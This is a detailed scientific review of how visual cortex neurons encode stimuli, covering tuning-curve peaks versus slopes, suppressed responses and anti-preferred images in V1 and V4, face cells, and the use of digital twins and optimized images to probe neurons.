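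Butts and Goldman first tried a model neuron with a Gaussian tuning curve 30° wide. When the noise at the peak was 5% of the peak rate, the neuron best encoded stimuli 37° to either side of the peak. When they made the noise four times larger, the neuron best encoded the stimulus at the peak.

When noise is high, a neuron is more informative near its peak than on its slopes, because noise makes intermediate responses ambiguous. A middling firing rate could come from a stimulus on the slope, from a less preferred stimulus whose response was raised by noise, or from a more preferred one whose response was lowered. A very high rate can only come from a stimulus near the peak, since no other stimulus has a higher average response that noise could lower. Low rates are the least informative, because any stimulus outside the cell's tuning range can produce them. When noise is low, the neuron is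 more informative on its slopes, where it can distinguish neighbouring stimuli.

V1 neurons seem to lie near the point where the best-encoded stimulus shifts from the peak of the tuning curve to its steep part. Butts and Goldman used published averages for V1, with a tuning width of 22°, a background rate of 16% of the peak and 39 spikes at the peak. For that cell on its own, the peak was the best-encoded stimulus. Tripling the cell's firing, which makes Poisson noise proportionally smaller, moved the best-encoded stimulus close to the steep part of the curve, though the peak was nearly as good. The short fixations of natural viewing leave fewer spikes to count, which should favour the peak.

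Other neurons can compensate for the noise. Crickets sense wind direction with four neurons whose preferred directions are 90° apart. Butts and Goldman measured what one neuron adds by calculating how much information the group lost without it. At the noise level measured in real crickets, the neuron added most on the slopes of its tuning curve. With three times the noise, it added most where its curve crossed its neighbours', and it added most at its peak only with five times the noise. In isolation, the same neuron was already most informative at its peak with three times the noise. Yarrow and Seriès found that in large populations the best-encoded stimuli are on the slopes, as Fisher information predicts.

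The task alone can also determine whether a neuron is most informative at its peak or on its slopes. When Butts and Goldman limited the stimuli to two directions 6° apart, the slopes were most informative at every noise level they tried. When the two directions were opposite, the peak was always most informative, because one stimulus fell outside the tuning curve and the task was only to distinguish the neuron's response to the other from background firing.

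### How a population can use both

If neurons have independent noise, a population's Fisher information is the sum of each neuron's. In a large population of cells like the one in the table, with preferred orientations spread evenly, the cells firing above half their maximum produce 76% of the spikes but only 29% of the Fisher information about any grating's orientation. Cells firing below half their maximum provide the other 71%. Background firing of 5 spikes per second would reduce that share, but it would still be more than half. This matters for the critics' case because natural images seldom drive V1 neurons above half their maximum.

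People can tell apart gratings that differ by only 0.3° to 0.5°, about a tenth of the best threshold for the single cell. Roughly 115 to 320 of these imagined cells could match that performance, given a full second of firing. Real neurons share some of their noise, which makes the total harder to calculate and can limit the benefit of adding more cells. Butts and Goldman cite estimates ranging from as few as four neurons, for telling opposite directions of motion apart, to more than 100.

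A single reading rule can use peaks for one task and slopes for another. Jazayeri and Movshon (2006), in *Optimal representation of sensory information by neural populations*, start from the likelihood of each possible stimulus given all the neurons' spike counts $n_i$. If the counts are Poisson and independent, and the tuning curves together cover all stimuli evenly, then, apart from terms that are the same for every stimulus,

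$$\log L(s) = \sum_i n_i \log f_i(s).$$

To choose between two stimuli, the reader subtracts one log-likelihood from the other, which gives each neuron the weight $\log f_i(s_1) - \log f_i(s_2)$. Jazayeri and Movshon apply this to area MT, a region beyond V1 where most neurons respond selectively to the direction of motion. With the tuning curves they assume there, the weight is proportional to

$$\cos(s_1 - p_i) - \cos(s_2 - p_i),$$

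where $p_i$ is the neuron's preferred direction. For two opposite directions, a neuron that prefers one of them gets the largest possible weight, 2. For directions 12° apart, the same neuron gets a weight of only 0.02, because it responds almost equally to both. A neuron whose preferred direction lies 60° to one side of their midpoint gets 0.18, about eight times as much. Neurons tuned much farther away hardly fire to either stimulus, so they add little, as Jazayeri and Movshon (2007) point out.

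### Experiments on detection and discrimination

Regan and Beverley tested the idea in people in 1985. Staring at a high-contrast grating temporarily reduces the responses of neurons that prefer its orientation. If observers use the slopes of tuning curves to discriminate orientations, this should impair discrimination most at orientations some way from the adapting one. As predicted, adaptation made observers worse at telling apart gratings tilted 10° to 20° from the adapting grating, but hardly affected their ability to detect them. For gratings parallel to the adapting one, detection got worse and discrimination improved.

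Hol and Treue (2001), in *Different populations of neurons contribute to the detection and discrimination*, found a similar split for motion, also using adaptation in people. They concluded that detecting motion relies on neurons tuned to the direction shown, while discriminating its direction relies on neurons that prefer directions 40° to 60° away.

These results fit the slope account well, but some of the improvement in people could come from changes within the adapted cells rather than from greater reliance on others. In recordings from 28 complex cells, adapting to one of two gratings 14° apart reduced the cells' variability as well as their responses. After adaptation, a cell distinguished the two gratings correctly 73% of the time on average, up from 64%.

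Recordings during a task give more direct evidence. Purushothaman and Bradley (2005) recorded from MT while monkeys judged small differences in the direction of motion, and compared each neuron's activity with the monkey's decisions. According to Jazayeri and Movshon, neurons with preferred directions quite far from the two alternatives had more weight in the monkeys' choices than neurons tuned to the alternatives themselves. Butts and Goldman add that matching the monkeys' performance required pooling more than 20 neurons. But in a detection task, Bosking and Maunsell's recordings from MT agreed with the prediction that neurons tuned to the expected direction matter most. The relation between firing and choice is only a correlation, and could partly reflect signals returning to MT as the monkey decides.

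### What changes with practice

If slopes limit fine discrimination, training might steepen them. Schoups and colleagues reported this in V1 in 2001. They trained monkeys to identify small differences around one orientation, then measured the tuning curves of neurons with receptive fields at trained and untrained locations. At the trained orientation, the curves became steeper only in the neurons most likely to contribute to the judgement. The curves did not change at orientations the monkeys had not practised.

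*Physiological correlates of perceptual learning in monkey V1 and V2* (2002) found much less change. After more than six months of practice, the monkeys could discriminate orientations far better than untrained monkeys or people, but most properties of their V1 neurons were the same at trained and untrained locations. Slightly fewer neurons preferred the trained orientation, and V1's overall response to it was a little weaker. Models suggested that the monkeys had improved by combining unchanged signals from V1 more effectively.

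The two monkey studies disagree about whether learning alters V1, but later work is consistent with the first result. Neuroscience News' *Spot the Difference* reports that an experiment on tree shrews, small mammals related to primates, linked improved orientation discrimination to changes in the tuning of the relevant V1 neurons. But neither monkey study suggests that practice works by increasing the number of neurons that prefer the trained orientation, which one might expect if neurons were most informative at their peaks.

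The clearest case of responses becoming more informative without a consistent change in their peak comes from V4, a later visual area. In *Perceptual learning of fine contrast discrimination changes neuronal tuning and population coding*, Sanayei, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained two monkeys to judge whether a pattern had more or less contrast than an earlier one, which was always at 30%. They recorded from the same sites, 29 in one monkey and 20 in the other, for several weeks. As the monkeys improved, the response curves became steeper at 30% contrast, and the responses distinguished 29% from 31% more reliably. Neither the range between the lowest and highest responses nor the sites' tuning to orientation or stripe width changed consistently. Someone who recorded only the contrast that produced each site's strongest response could have missed the improvement.

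### More than one dimension

The calculation with the Gaussian curve varies only orientation. A real grating also has a contrast, a position and a stripe width, and any of them can change a neuron's firing. Menke shows that for several dimensions the Fisher information of one Poisson neuron becomes a matrix,

$$J = \frac{1}{f}\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^{\mathsf T},$$

where $\nabla f$ points in the direction of stimulus change that raises the rate fastest. The neuron provides information about changes along that direction and none about changes at right angles to it. Only other neurons, with gradients in other directions, can show whether a grating has rotated or faded.

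A neuron's response can therefore also be at a peak in one dimension and on a slope in another. Suppose the response is the contrast $c$ multiplied by an orientation curve $g(\theta)$. The Fisher information about contrast is then $T g(\theta)/c$, which is largest at the preferred orientation. A cell that prefers vertical is therefore least useful for detecting a slight tilt in a vertical grating and most useful for detecting a drop in its contrast.

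The same reasoning applies to a preferred image found by searching over all images with a fixed amount of contrast. If the response varies smoothly, its slope at that image is zero in every direction the search allows. The neuron may distinguish the image very well from a blank screen or from most other images, but it is insensitive to small changes in the image's shape, position or orientation.

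## Do weak and suppressed responses show selectivity of their own?

Under Barlow's doctrine, weak firing means only that a neuron's trigger feature is probably absent. That is reasonable for a neuron that is normally silent, because no image can lower its firing further. But many neurons fire even when the screen is blank, and an image can lower their firing as well as raise it. If the images that lower a neuron's firing share some feature, the neuron is selective at both ends of its range, and its preferred stimulus describes only the high end.

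*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) looked for this second kind of selectivity in macaque V1 and V4 and in mouse visual cortex.

### Firing around a baseline

A small change to the standard model shows why the baseline matters. Suppose a neuron's drive $L$ is Gaussian across natural images, with standard deviation $s$, and the neuron adds a constant $b$ before its firing threshold:

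$$r = \max(0,\; b + L).$$

If $b$ is positive, the neuron fires at rate $b$ when the screen is blank. If $b$ is negative, the drive has to overcome a threshold before the neuron fires at all. One can measure how lopsided the responses are by their skewness,

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^3}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2\right)^{3/2}},$$

which is zero for a symmetrical distribution and large when most responses are low and a few are very high.

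| Constant $b$ | Images that leave the neuron silent | Skewness |
|---|---|---|
| $-s$ | 84% | 4.1 |
| 0 | 50% | 1.6 |
| $s$ | 16% | 0.6 |
| $2s$ | 2% | 0.1 |

The filter, and therefore the preferred stimulus, is the same in every row. In the first row, most images produce no response. In the last row, almost every image produces a different firing rate, and images that resemble a photographic negative of the filter produce the lowest rates.

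Karantzas and colleagues analysed 453 neurons from V1 and 394 from V4, with two monkeys for each area. The V1 recordings came from an earlier study. The monkeys held their gaze still while they were shown 15 images in a row, each for 120 milliseconds, and a session included between 7,500 and 15,000 different images. The researchers trained digital twins on the responses and tested them on held-out images. They kept the neurons whose predicted responses correlated above 0.4 with their average recorded responses, which left 443 in V1 and 205 in V4.

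They used the twins to predict each neuron's responses to 1.2 million photographs from the public ImageNet collection, and calculated the skewness of those responses. They also measured each neuron's baseline firing during the 300 milliseconds of grey screen before the images. Neurons with higher baselines tended to have less skewed responses. Their median response to the photographs was also higher, so their firing moved both above and below the baseline.

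Karantzas and colleagues treated neurons with a skewness above 2.0 as sparse and those below it as non-sparse, or graded.

| Area | Graded neurons | Sparse neurons |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 315 (71%) | 128 (29%) |
| V4 | 168 (82%) | 37 (18%) |

The skewness cutoff of 2.0 was chosen for convenience, since the neurons formed a continuum with no gap between the two groups. A skewness below 2.0 also does not prove that images can suppress a neuron. The neuron in the second row of the first table has a skewness of 1.6 and would count as graded, but its resting rate is zero, so its firing cannot fall below baseline. The squared-drive model of a complex cell has a skewness of exactly 2. Firing below baseline is better evidence of suppression than low skewness.

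The 71% probably overstates how common graded neurons are in V1, because electrodes tend to miss quiet neurons, and neurons with low baselines were less often graded.

### What the least exciting images have in common

Karantzas and colleagues used two methods to find the images that excite each neuron most and least. They selected the photographs with the highest and lowest predicted responses. They also used activation maximization on the digital twin to generate a most exciting input, and minimized the response in the same way to generate a least exciting input. They held total contrast fixed, so the procedure could not lower the response just by fading the image to grey.

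The least exciting inputs of graded neurons had as much visible structure as the most exciting ones. They contained particular combinations of orientation, stripe width and position in V1, and contours, textures and colour combinations that differed from the preferred ones in V4.

For each graded neuron, the researchers took the ten most activating and ten least activating images. They used DreamSim, a network tuned to match human judgements of similarity, to compare the images in each set with one another and with random images. The least activating images resembled one another about as much as the most activating ones did. In V1, the most activating images were significantly more similar to one another than to random images for 293 of the 315 graded neurons, and the least activating images were for 281. In V4, this was true of both sets for all 168 graded neurons.

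The least activating images were more likely than random photographs to strongly excite or suppress other neurons in the same area, even in the other monkey, so they were not just poor stimuli in general.

The standard model of simple cells already predicts some selectivity in their weakest responses. When Karantzas and colleagues ran 200,000 images through a simulated simple cell, the least activating images had the same orientation as the most activating ones, but their stripes were shifted so that light and dark fell in the wrong places. A simulated complex cell built from the same filter had no coherent set of least activating images, because many unrelated images bring its response close to zero, its minimum.

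In the recorded V1 neurons, unlike in either simulation, the least exciting inputs could also differ from the preferred ones in orientation, stripe width and texture. This is the best evidence that suppression adds something that cannot be learned from preferred stimuli alone. But the evidence consists of examples, and Karantzas and colleagues have not measured which features distinguish each neuron's most and least exciting inputs. It is therefore unclear how many of the 315 graded V1 neurons are more than simple cells with a raised baseline.

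They found a similar pattern in eight mice. They recorded 598 neurons in V1 and 476 in two neighbouring areas, kept the 999 that passed the same accuracy test, and screened 200,000 images. The neurons again ranged continuously from sparse to graded, those with higher baselines tended to have lower skewness, and graded neurons had coherent images at both extremes of their response. The features differed from those in monkeys. The mouse result supports the claim that two-sided selectivity is widespread, but the researchers described the coherence of the mouse images rather than scoring it.

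### How much the two extremes explain

A neuron could have two coherent extremes and still respond to ordinary images in a way that has little to do with either. Karantzas and colleagues tested this in V4 by giving each of about 200,000 images two coordinates: its similarity to the neuron's most activating image, $s^+$, and to its least activating image, $s^-$. They then fitted

$$\hat r(s) = \beta_0 + \beta_+\,\mathrm{sim}(s, s^+) + \beta_-\,\mathrm{sim}(s, s^-)$$

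to the twin's predicted responses.

| Reference images | Variance explained, graded V4 neurons | Variance explained, sparse V4 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least activating | 23% | 13% |
| Two random images | 4% | 2% |

Replacing either the most or the least activating image with a random one made the fit significantly worse for graded neurons, but only the most activating image mattered for sparse neurons. So describing a sparse neuron by its preferred stimulus alone, as older work did, loses little that the least activating image could add.

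Even for graded neurons, the two-extreme description leaves about 77% of the variance unexplained. Noise cannot account for this, because the description was fitted to a model's predictions, which do not vary from trial to trial. Some of the shortfall may come from the similarity measure, DreamSim. The fit was worse in V1 than in V4 even though the V1 twins were more accurate, probably because DreamSim is less suited to the simple features that V1 neurons respond to. A weighted sum of two similarities is also crude. The twins are imperfect too, and one at the 0.4 cutoff explains only 16% of the variance in a neuron's average recorded responses. "Excited by A and suppressed by B" summarizes a graded neuron better than "prefers A", but it still predicts most responses poorly.

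There is a plausible reason for a neuron to use both directions. The information in its response is

$$I = H(r) - H(r \mid s),$$

the variety of its responses minus the part that is noise. A noiseless neuron that fires strongly to 5% of images and stays at its baseline for the rest conveys 0.29 bits per image. If another 5% of images push it below the baseline, it conveys 0.57 bits, about twice as much. The cost is energy, since the neuron has to keep firing in order to have a rate that images can lower. The baseline also has to be fairly high for suppression to be noticeable quickly. With Poisson noise, a neuron with a baseline of 10 spikes per second will be silent in 37% of tenth-of-a-second windows by chance, compared with 5% for a baseline of 30. Karantzas and colleagues add that the benefit depends on both features turning up often, and independently, in what the animal sees.

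### From the digital twin to the animal

Reviewers for eLife were largely enthusiastic about *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, and the journal's assessment called the evidence compelling. In comments published with the paper, one reviewer asked whether the V4 results were valid, given that the twins predicted only about half of the recorded V4 neurons well. Karantzas and colleagues replied that V4 neurons are harder to model and that they had analyzed only the well-predicted ones. This addresses the concern for those neurons but leaves open how the other half behave.

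The same reviewer pointed out that equal total contrast does not mean equal effective contrast for a nonlinear neuron. Karantzas and colleagues conceded that contrast could still explain part of the suppression. The reviewer also doubted that "dual-feature selectivity" was a major conceptual advance, since earlier work had shown that suppression depends on the stimulus. The reviewer also questioned the use of a human similarity measure for monkey neurons. The other reviewer asked to see neurons near the skewness cutoff, and Karantzas and colleagues replied that their main findings did not depend on the exact cutoff. They revised the text but added no new analyses.

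The reviewers' main concern was that nobody had checked the twins' predictions for the 1.2 million photographs. Karantzas and colleagues did check predictions against existing recordings, but only for 75 test images in V1 and 150 in V4. For each neuron, they looked up the recorded response to the test image with the lowest predicted response. Graded neurons usually fired below their baseline. For sparse neurons the prediction was little better than chance, because nearly all their low responses were about the same. With so few test images, the one with the lowest prediction is a much milder stimulus than the lowest of 1.2 million. The researchers also confirmed the extremes with independently trained networks, which makes a quirk of one network less likely but is still a comparison between models.

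In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) tested predicted best and worst images on real V4 neurons. They trained models on a macaque's responses, searched 500,000 natural images for the ten that each model neuron responded to most and the ten it responded to least, and showed these to the animal in a later session. For the typical neuron, the median response to the predicted best images was higher than 98.5% of its responses to random images, while the median response to the predicted worst, or "anti-preferred", images was higher than only 5.5%. The anti-preferred images also evoked less firing than the blank screen that followed them, so they suppressed the neuron, although it may fire extra spikes when suppression ends, which could exaggerate the difference. Natural anti-preferred images suppressed real neurons more than optimized ones did, which is a reason for caution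 about least exciting inputs that have been tested only on a digital twin.

Gondur and colleagues also tested whether the preferred images alone were enough. They trained networks to imitate each V4 model neuron from a limited number of examples. With fewer than 5,000 images, networks trained on both extremes predicted responses to ordinary images better than networks trained on a random selection. Networks trained only on preferred images did worse than those trained on a random selection.

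People showed the same pattern when they had to guess which of two images a model neuron would respond to more. Seeing only its preferred images beforehand helped little, but seeing both sets improved their guesses. For units of ResNet50, an artificial network that recognizes objects, the preferred images alone helped people as much as both sets. The network sets these units' negative values to zero. Their responses had a median skewness of 2.06 in a middle layer and 4.43 in one late layer, compared with 0.87 for the V4 neurons.

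The two extremes did not seem to be opposites, either. V4 model neurons with similar preferred images usually had different anti-preferred images, so a neuron's preferred image does not predict its anti-preferred one. Karantzas and colleagues also found no consistent relationship between the two. Gondur and colleagues argue that this roughly doubles the number of features a population can represent. To recognize objects from the model neurons' responses with the same accuracy, they needed about 2.5 times as many neurons if they kept only the high responses. This shows that the low responses contain useful information about objects, but it does not show that later brain areas use it.

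### Putting both extremes into words

If the images that barely activate a neuron share a theme, someone should be able to describe it. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) automated such descriptions for 438 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons. They used digital twins built from the same recordings as Karantzas and colleagues'. For each neuron they took the 15 photographs that activated it most and, if the neuron was graded, the 15 that activated it least. A language model wrote a detailed caption for each photograph, then condensed each set of captions into a short description. For one V4 neuron, it described a prominent, high-contrast, eye-like feature.

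Lad and colleagues tested a description by having an image generator make new pictures from it. They rotated, resized and shifted these pictures to find the version that worked best on the twin, and recorded where the predicted response fell among the neuron's responses to natural images. As a control, they adjusted random photographs in the same way. The table gives the share of neurons for which at least one picture reached the target.

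| Target | V1, from descriptions | V1, random photographs | V4, from descriptions | V4, random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 5% of responses | 96.1% | 8.1% | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| Lowest 10% | 59.5% | 43.8% | 99.4% | 45.2% |
| Lowest 5% | 56.6% | 23.5% | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| Lowest 1% | 47.8% | 4.0% | 78.9% | 0.0% |

Descriptions of suppressing images worked as well as descriptions of activating images in V4, but in V1 they worked for just over half of the graded neurons. Relaxing the target from the lowest 1% of responses to the lowest 10% raised that share by only 12 percentage points, so most of the failures were not close.

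Lad and colleagues suggest that ordinary language may be too coarse for features such as exact orientation and stripe width. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the activating descriptions had to specify the same kinds of feature and succeeded for 96% of V1 neurons. Their other suggestion seems more likely: many different kinds of image may suppress a V1 neuron, and a single description blurs them together. That would fit the simulated complex cell, whose least activating images had nothing in common. (Lad and colleagues also developed their instructions to the language model on V4 neurons, which may have put V1 at a disadvantage.)

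The V4 result has limits. Lad and colleagues ran every test on a digital twin and showed none of the pictures to a monkey. The twin for V4, the language model and the image generator had all learned from similar kinds of photograph, so they may agree with one another more than they would with a neuron. The control is evidence against this being the full explanation, but it doesn't show that the descriptions would hold for other kinds of image. Reaching the highest or lowest 5% is also less demanding than matching the 15 photographs behind the description. A pair of descriptions that correctly identifies both extremes may not predict the 90% of responses in between.

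### Face cells and objects that are not faces

Physiologists often use shorter descriptions than these, such as "face cells" for neurons that respond more to faces than to other things. These cells occur in clusters in the inferotemporal cortex, a region beyond V4 that is important for recognizing objects. Researchers have studied them almost entirely with pictures of faces, and the name encourages this by implying that their responses to anything else are unimportant.

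Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*. They analysed how neurons in and around macaque face clusters responded to hundreds of objects. The responses to objects other than faces were graded, and the researchers could predict from these alone how strongly a neuron favoured faces. The same responses also revealed things about the cells' tuning that responses to real faces did not. They report that colour and simple shape properties did not explain the connection between a neuron's responses to other objects and its preference for faces.

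Selectivity among weak responses is a problem for naming a cell after the category that excites it most. Suppose a cell's firing depends on where an image falls along one axis in a space of visual features. Faces lie near one end of the axis, and shoes, clocks and chairs are scattered along the rest. The cell responds most to faces, so calling it a face cell correctly describes its maximum. But the same rule determines its response to every object, so its different responses to a shoe and a clock are evidence about that rule. An experimenter who shows only faces sees a narrow part of the axis and may mistake the rule for something specific to faces.

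How face-like an object looks to people does not fully determine how strongly face cells respond to it. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* compared objects in which people tend to see an illusory face with ordinary objects that people had rated as equally face-like, and found that face cells responded slightly more to the objects with illusory faces. This is some evidence against the explanation that face cells respond to some objects because those objects look a bit like faces.

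The timing of the responses poses a more serious challenge to the single-axis account. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Yuelin Shi and colleagues (2026) worked out each face cell's preferred axis twice, once from its responses to faces and once from its responses to other objects. If a cell used one axis for everything, the two should have matched, but overall they were uncorrelated. At first, the face axis lined up with the object axis, which pointed towards faces in general and so suited detecting them. About 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, the face axis changed, and different cells then favoured different facial features.

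The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face recognition debate* reports that faces reconstructed from the later responses contained more information about identity. A cell's weak responses to shoes and clocks may therefore show how it helps to detect a face but not how it helps to tell faces apart a moment later, and the name "face cell" does not distinguish between these two jobs.

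## When does the strongest stimulus determine the rest of the response?

Knowing which image drives a neuron most strongly is sometimes enough to rank every other image, but for some neurons it reveals nothing about what causes most of the firing. Three imaginary neurons show why.

To keep the comparison fair, suppose every image has the same total contrast, so that an image $x$ is a list of pixel values whose squares add up to 1. Its similarity to a pattern $k$ of the same size is $k\cdot x$, the sum of their pixel-by-pixel products. This is 1 if the two are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the photographic negative of the other.

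### Three model neurons

The simplest neuron passes the output of one linear filter through an increasing function:

$$r = f(k\cdot x).$$

Its best image is the filter $k$, as in the standard model without the normalizing neighbours. Similarity to $k$ also determines how all other images rank. An image with a similarity of 0.8 to $k$ evokes more firing than one with a similarity of 0.5, whatever $f$ is. The function only determines the size of the gap. The second image evokes 63% as much firing as the first if $f$ is a straight line through zero, and 39% as much if $f$ squares its input.

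The energy model of a complex cell has two unrelated filters, with stripes a quarter of a cycle apart, and adds their squared outputs:

$$r = (k_1\cdot x)^2 + (k_2\cdot x)^2.$$

Any image of the form $\cos\varphi\,k_1 + \sin\varphi\,k_2$ evokes the maximum response of 1, because $\cos^2\varphi + \sin^2\varphi = 1$. These images form a circle, and moving around it slides the stripes across the receptive field. A search for the best image will stop somewhere on the circle, say at $k_1$.

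| Image | Similarity to $k_1$ | Response |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $k_1$ mixed with an unrelated pattern $u$ ($0.6k_1 + 0.8u$) | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| $k_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| Photographic negative of $k_1$ | −1 | 1 |

The mixture evokes the weakest response of the four images, and the other three tie. An experimenter who assumed the neuron had one filter would rank the mixture second and the negative last. The single picture does not show the neuron's invariance, meaning a change to the image that leaves the response the same. The whole circle would be enough to determine the rest of the response, because the response to any image is the square of its similarity to the nearest member of the circle.

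The third neuron takes the larger of a full response to pattern A and a half response to an unrelated pattern B:

$$r = \max\left(0,\; a\cdot x,\; \tfrac12\, b\cdot x\right).$$

The neuron's best image is A alone, because any contrast given to B is taken from A. Suppose that the neuron meets only these two patterns, and that B is 100 times as common. For each unit of activity that A causes, B causes $100 \times 0.5 = 50$, so B accounts for 50/51, or 98%, of the total. B would account for half of the total if it were only twice as common as A.

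Gradient ascent climbs to B if it starts from an image more than twice as similar to B as to A, because such an image drives the neuron through B. It stops there, at a response of 0.5, because any small change to B lowers the response. About 43% of random starting points that evoke any response would end at B. But an experimenter might well keep only the highest result and report A alone.

The neuron's best image depends on how it combines the two patterns. If it added them, as $a\cdot x + \tfrac12 b\cdot x$, it would have a single filter and its best image would contain both, with A twice as strong as B. Because it takes the larger of the two instead, its best image doesn't contain B, although it is as sensitive to B alone as it would be if it added them.

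The best image $x^*$ is therefore enough, together with a response curve, when

$$r(x) = f(x^*\cdot x)$$

for some increasing function $f$, so that the response depends only on similarity to one pattern. It misleads when other patterns can drive the neuron by another route. If those patterns work equally well, one needs the whole set of best images. If they work less well, even that set leaves them out. Virgili and Marre warn that for neurons that need complex models, there is no guarantee that any simple description exists.

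This doesn't settle what the third neuron is for, because that also depends on its target cell. If the target cell doesn't respond to activity below 0.6, B has no effect on it, even though B causes 98% of the neuron's activity. In that case, "detects A" is a good description of the neuron's effect on that cell.

### The dispute over artificial stimuli

Vision scientists disagree about which images would reveal how real V1 neurons behave. *In praise of artifice* (Rust and Movshon, 2005), written partly in reply to Olshausen and Field, makes the best case for simple, controlled patterns. Rust and Movshon agree that a good model should predict responses to natural scenes and that such scenes are the right test, but they object to using natural scenes to build the model.

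Their main reason is that the parts of natural images are correlated in ways that nobody fully understands. Suppose a neuron fires at photographs of horizons. It might respond to the horizontal line or to the bright sky above the dark land, and the two usually appear together in photographs. A drawn line on a uniform background separates them. Statistical methods can correct for the correlations, but only by assuming what kind of computation the neuron performs, which is what the experiment was meant to discover.

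Rust and Movshon also point out that by 2005, physiologists had used synthetic stimuli such as bars and gratings to find features missing from the old filter models: extra filters, adjustments for brightness, contrast and timing, adaptation to recent stimuli, and suppression from outside the receptive field. Models fitted to natural scenes usually left these out, so their poor predictions were no surprise.

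This is a strong argument about method, but it doesn't show that V1 was well understood. Rust and Movshon say that nobody had demonstrated a V1 response to natural images that the enlarged model couldn't explain. They also admit that nobody could yet fit the whole model to a single cell, so nobody had been able to test this.

In the same issue, *A natural approach to studying vision* (Felsen and Dan, 2005) argued that natural stimuli are vital, because most ideas about sensory processing came from simple stimulus sets that may not be enough to explain how animals handle real visual tasks. The experiment that Felsen and colleagues published that year partly supports each side, because natural patches revealed complex cells' extra sensitivity and controlled changes to the images then traced its cause. At the Vision Sciences Society's symposium *Artifice versus realism as an experimental methodology*,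 Movshon again argued that vision can be studied without natural images, even though it evolved in the natural world.

Rust and Movshon's general defense of artificial stimuli also supports the search for optimal ones. An optimized image is artificial too, and experimenters can blank out, shift or replace part of it and measure how the neuron's response changes. The search can also find preferences that a small stimulus set would miss. If an experimenter tested our third neuron with a set that contained B but not A, they would call it a B detector.

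One way to search beyond a hand-picked set of stimuli is to use neurons' recorded responses to guide an image-generating network towards images that evoke stronger responses, as in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (2019). The other way is to search on a digital twin, a model trained to predict the neurons' responses.

### Building a digital twin and testing it in animals

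Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most*, built digital twins of mouse V1 and then tested them on the same neurons. On the first day, they showed each of five awake mice 5,000 photographs once and another 100 photographs ten times each. Calcium imaging recorded more than 2,000 neurons per mouse. In slightly simplified form, the twin predicts the response of neuron $n$ as

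$$\hat r_n = g_n(b)\; f\big(w_n \cdot \Phi(I)[\,p_n + \Delta(e)\,]\big).$$

All the neurons share $\Phi(I)$, the output of three layers of filters and nonlinearities applied to the image $I$. Each neuron has its own position $p_n$ in the image and its own weights $w_n$ on the features found there. $\Delta(e)$ shifts that position to follow the mouse's eye, and $g_n(b)$ scales the response according to running and pupil size. The function $f$ turns the result into a response.

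Training adjusts all the weights in small steps that reduce the difference between predicted and recorded responses. Because the neurons share $\Phi$, recordings of thousands of neurons help fit the model of each one. On photographs held back from training, the twins reached 78% of the performance that the noise in the recordings allowed.

Overnight, Walker and colleagues chose 150 neurons per mouse that responded reliably and that the models predicted reasonably well. For each neuron, they used activation maximization to generate a most exciting input. Over the following days, they showed the mice these images, along with others matched in average brightness and contrast.

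| Compared with | Neurons that responded more to the most exciting input | Significantly more | Significantly less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear filter | 569 of 750 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 131 of 150 | 93 | 2 |
| Best of 5,000 photographs, cropped to the same area | 114 of 150 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, uncropped | 102 of 150 | 62 | 11 |

The images found using the twins did excite most of these neurons more strongly than the textbook stimulus. Many contained corners, checkerboards or curved strokes, which tests with gratings alone would not have revealed.

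Walker and colleagues also used each neuron's most exciting input as a linear filter, predicting the response to an image from its similarity to that input. These predictions were worse than those from the neuron's ordinary linear filter, even though the most exciting input usually evoked the stronger response. For a neuron with one filter, the two images would be identical. In mouse V1, then, the image that excites a neuron most is not the best single template for predicting its other responses.

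A digital twin also gives a better estimate of the maximum than the strongest response recorded in a session does. In the one mouse for which Walker and colleagues report these figures, only 1.6% of photographs were predicted to evoke more than half the response to the most exciting input, and 0.04% more than three quarters. These percentages are based on predicted responses to photographs cropped and matched in contrast to suit each neuron, so they aren't directly comparable with Tang's counts in monkeys, but strong responses are rare in both.

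Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo's conference paper *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis* (2018) describes a similar experiment in macaque V4. They recorded responses to 640 images of objects on unrelated backgrounds at 75 sites, where an electrode may pick up more than one neuron. They then fitted a mapping to these responses from a middle layer of AlexNet, a network already trained to recognize objects, without changing its weights. Starting from random noise, they generated five images for each site to try to drive its firing as high as possible.

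When they showed these images to the monkeys, 62 sites remained reliable. At 41 of them, at least one of the five images produced a stronger response than any of the 640 images had. They also tried to excite one site while keeping the others at baseline, which was harder. Only 19 of the 62 sites exceeded their previous maximum when targeted, and the non-target sites became quieter but not silent. The full study appeared as *Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (2019).

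Finding a stimulus that beats the best of 640 images shows that the search works, but it doesn't prove that the stimulus is the neuron's true optimum. A twin that predicts responses correctly also doesn't have to work like the brain. Virgili and Marre describe a deep network that reproduced how retinal cells respond when a flash is missing from a regular series. The modellers inferred from the network's parts which cells might produce the effect, but later work pointed to a different type of cell.

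### Images that work almost as well

Walker and colleagues found that searches from different starting points led to nearly the same image, and concluded that these neurons had few obvious invariances. The check is a sensible one. When Elumalai, Bashiri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pixels*, optimized three-dimensional shapes for a simulated complex cell, different starting points did lead to stripes in different positions. But it works only if the alternatives are exactly as good as the best image. Take a complex cell with a slight preference for one position of the stripes:

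$$r = \sqrt{(k_1\cdot x)^2 + (k_2\cdot x)^2} + 0.05\,k_1\cdot x.$$

Practically every search will end at $k_1$, even though $k_2$ evokes 95% of the maximum response and the negative of $k_1$ evokes 90%. Because the searches agree, their results don't reveal this nearly complete invariance.

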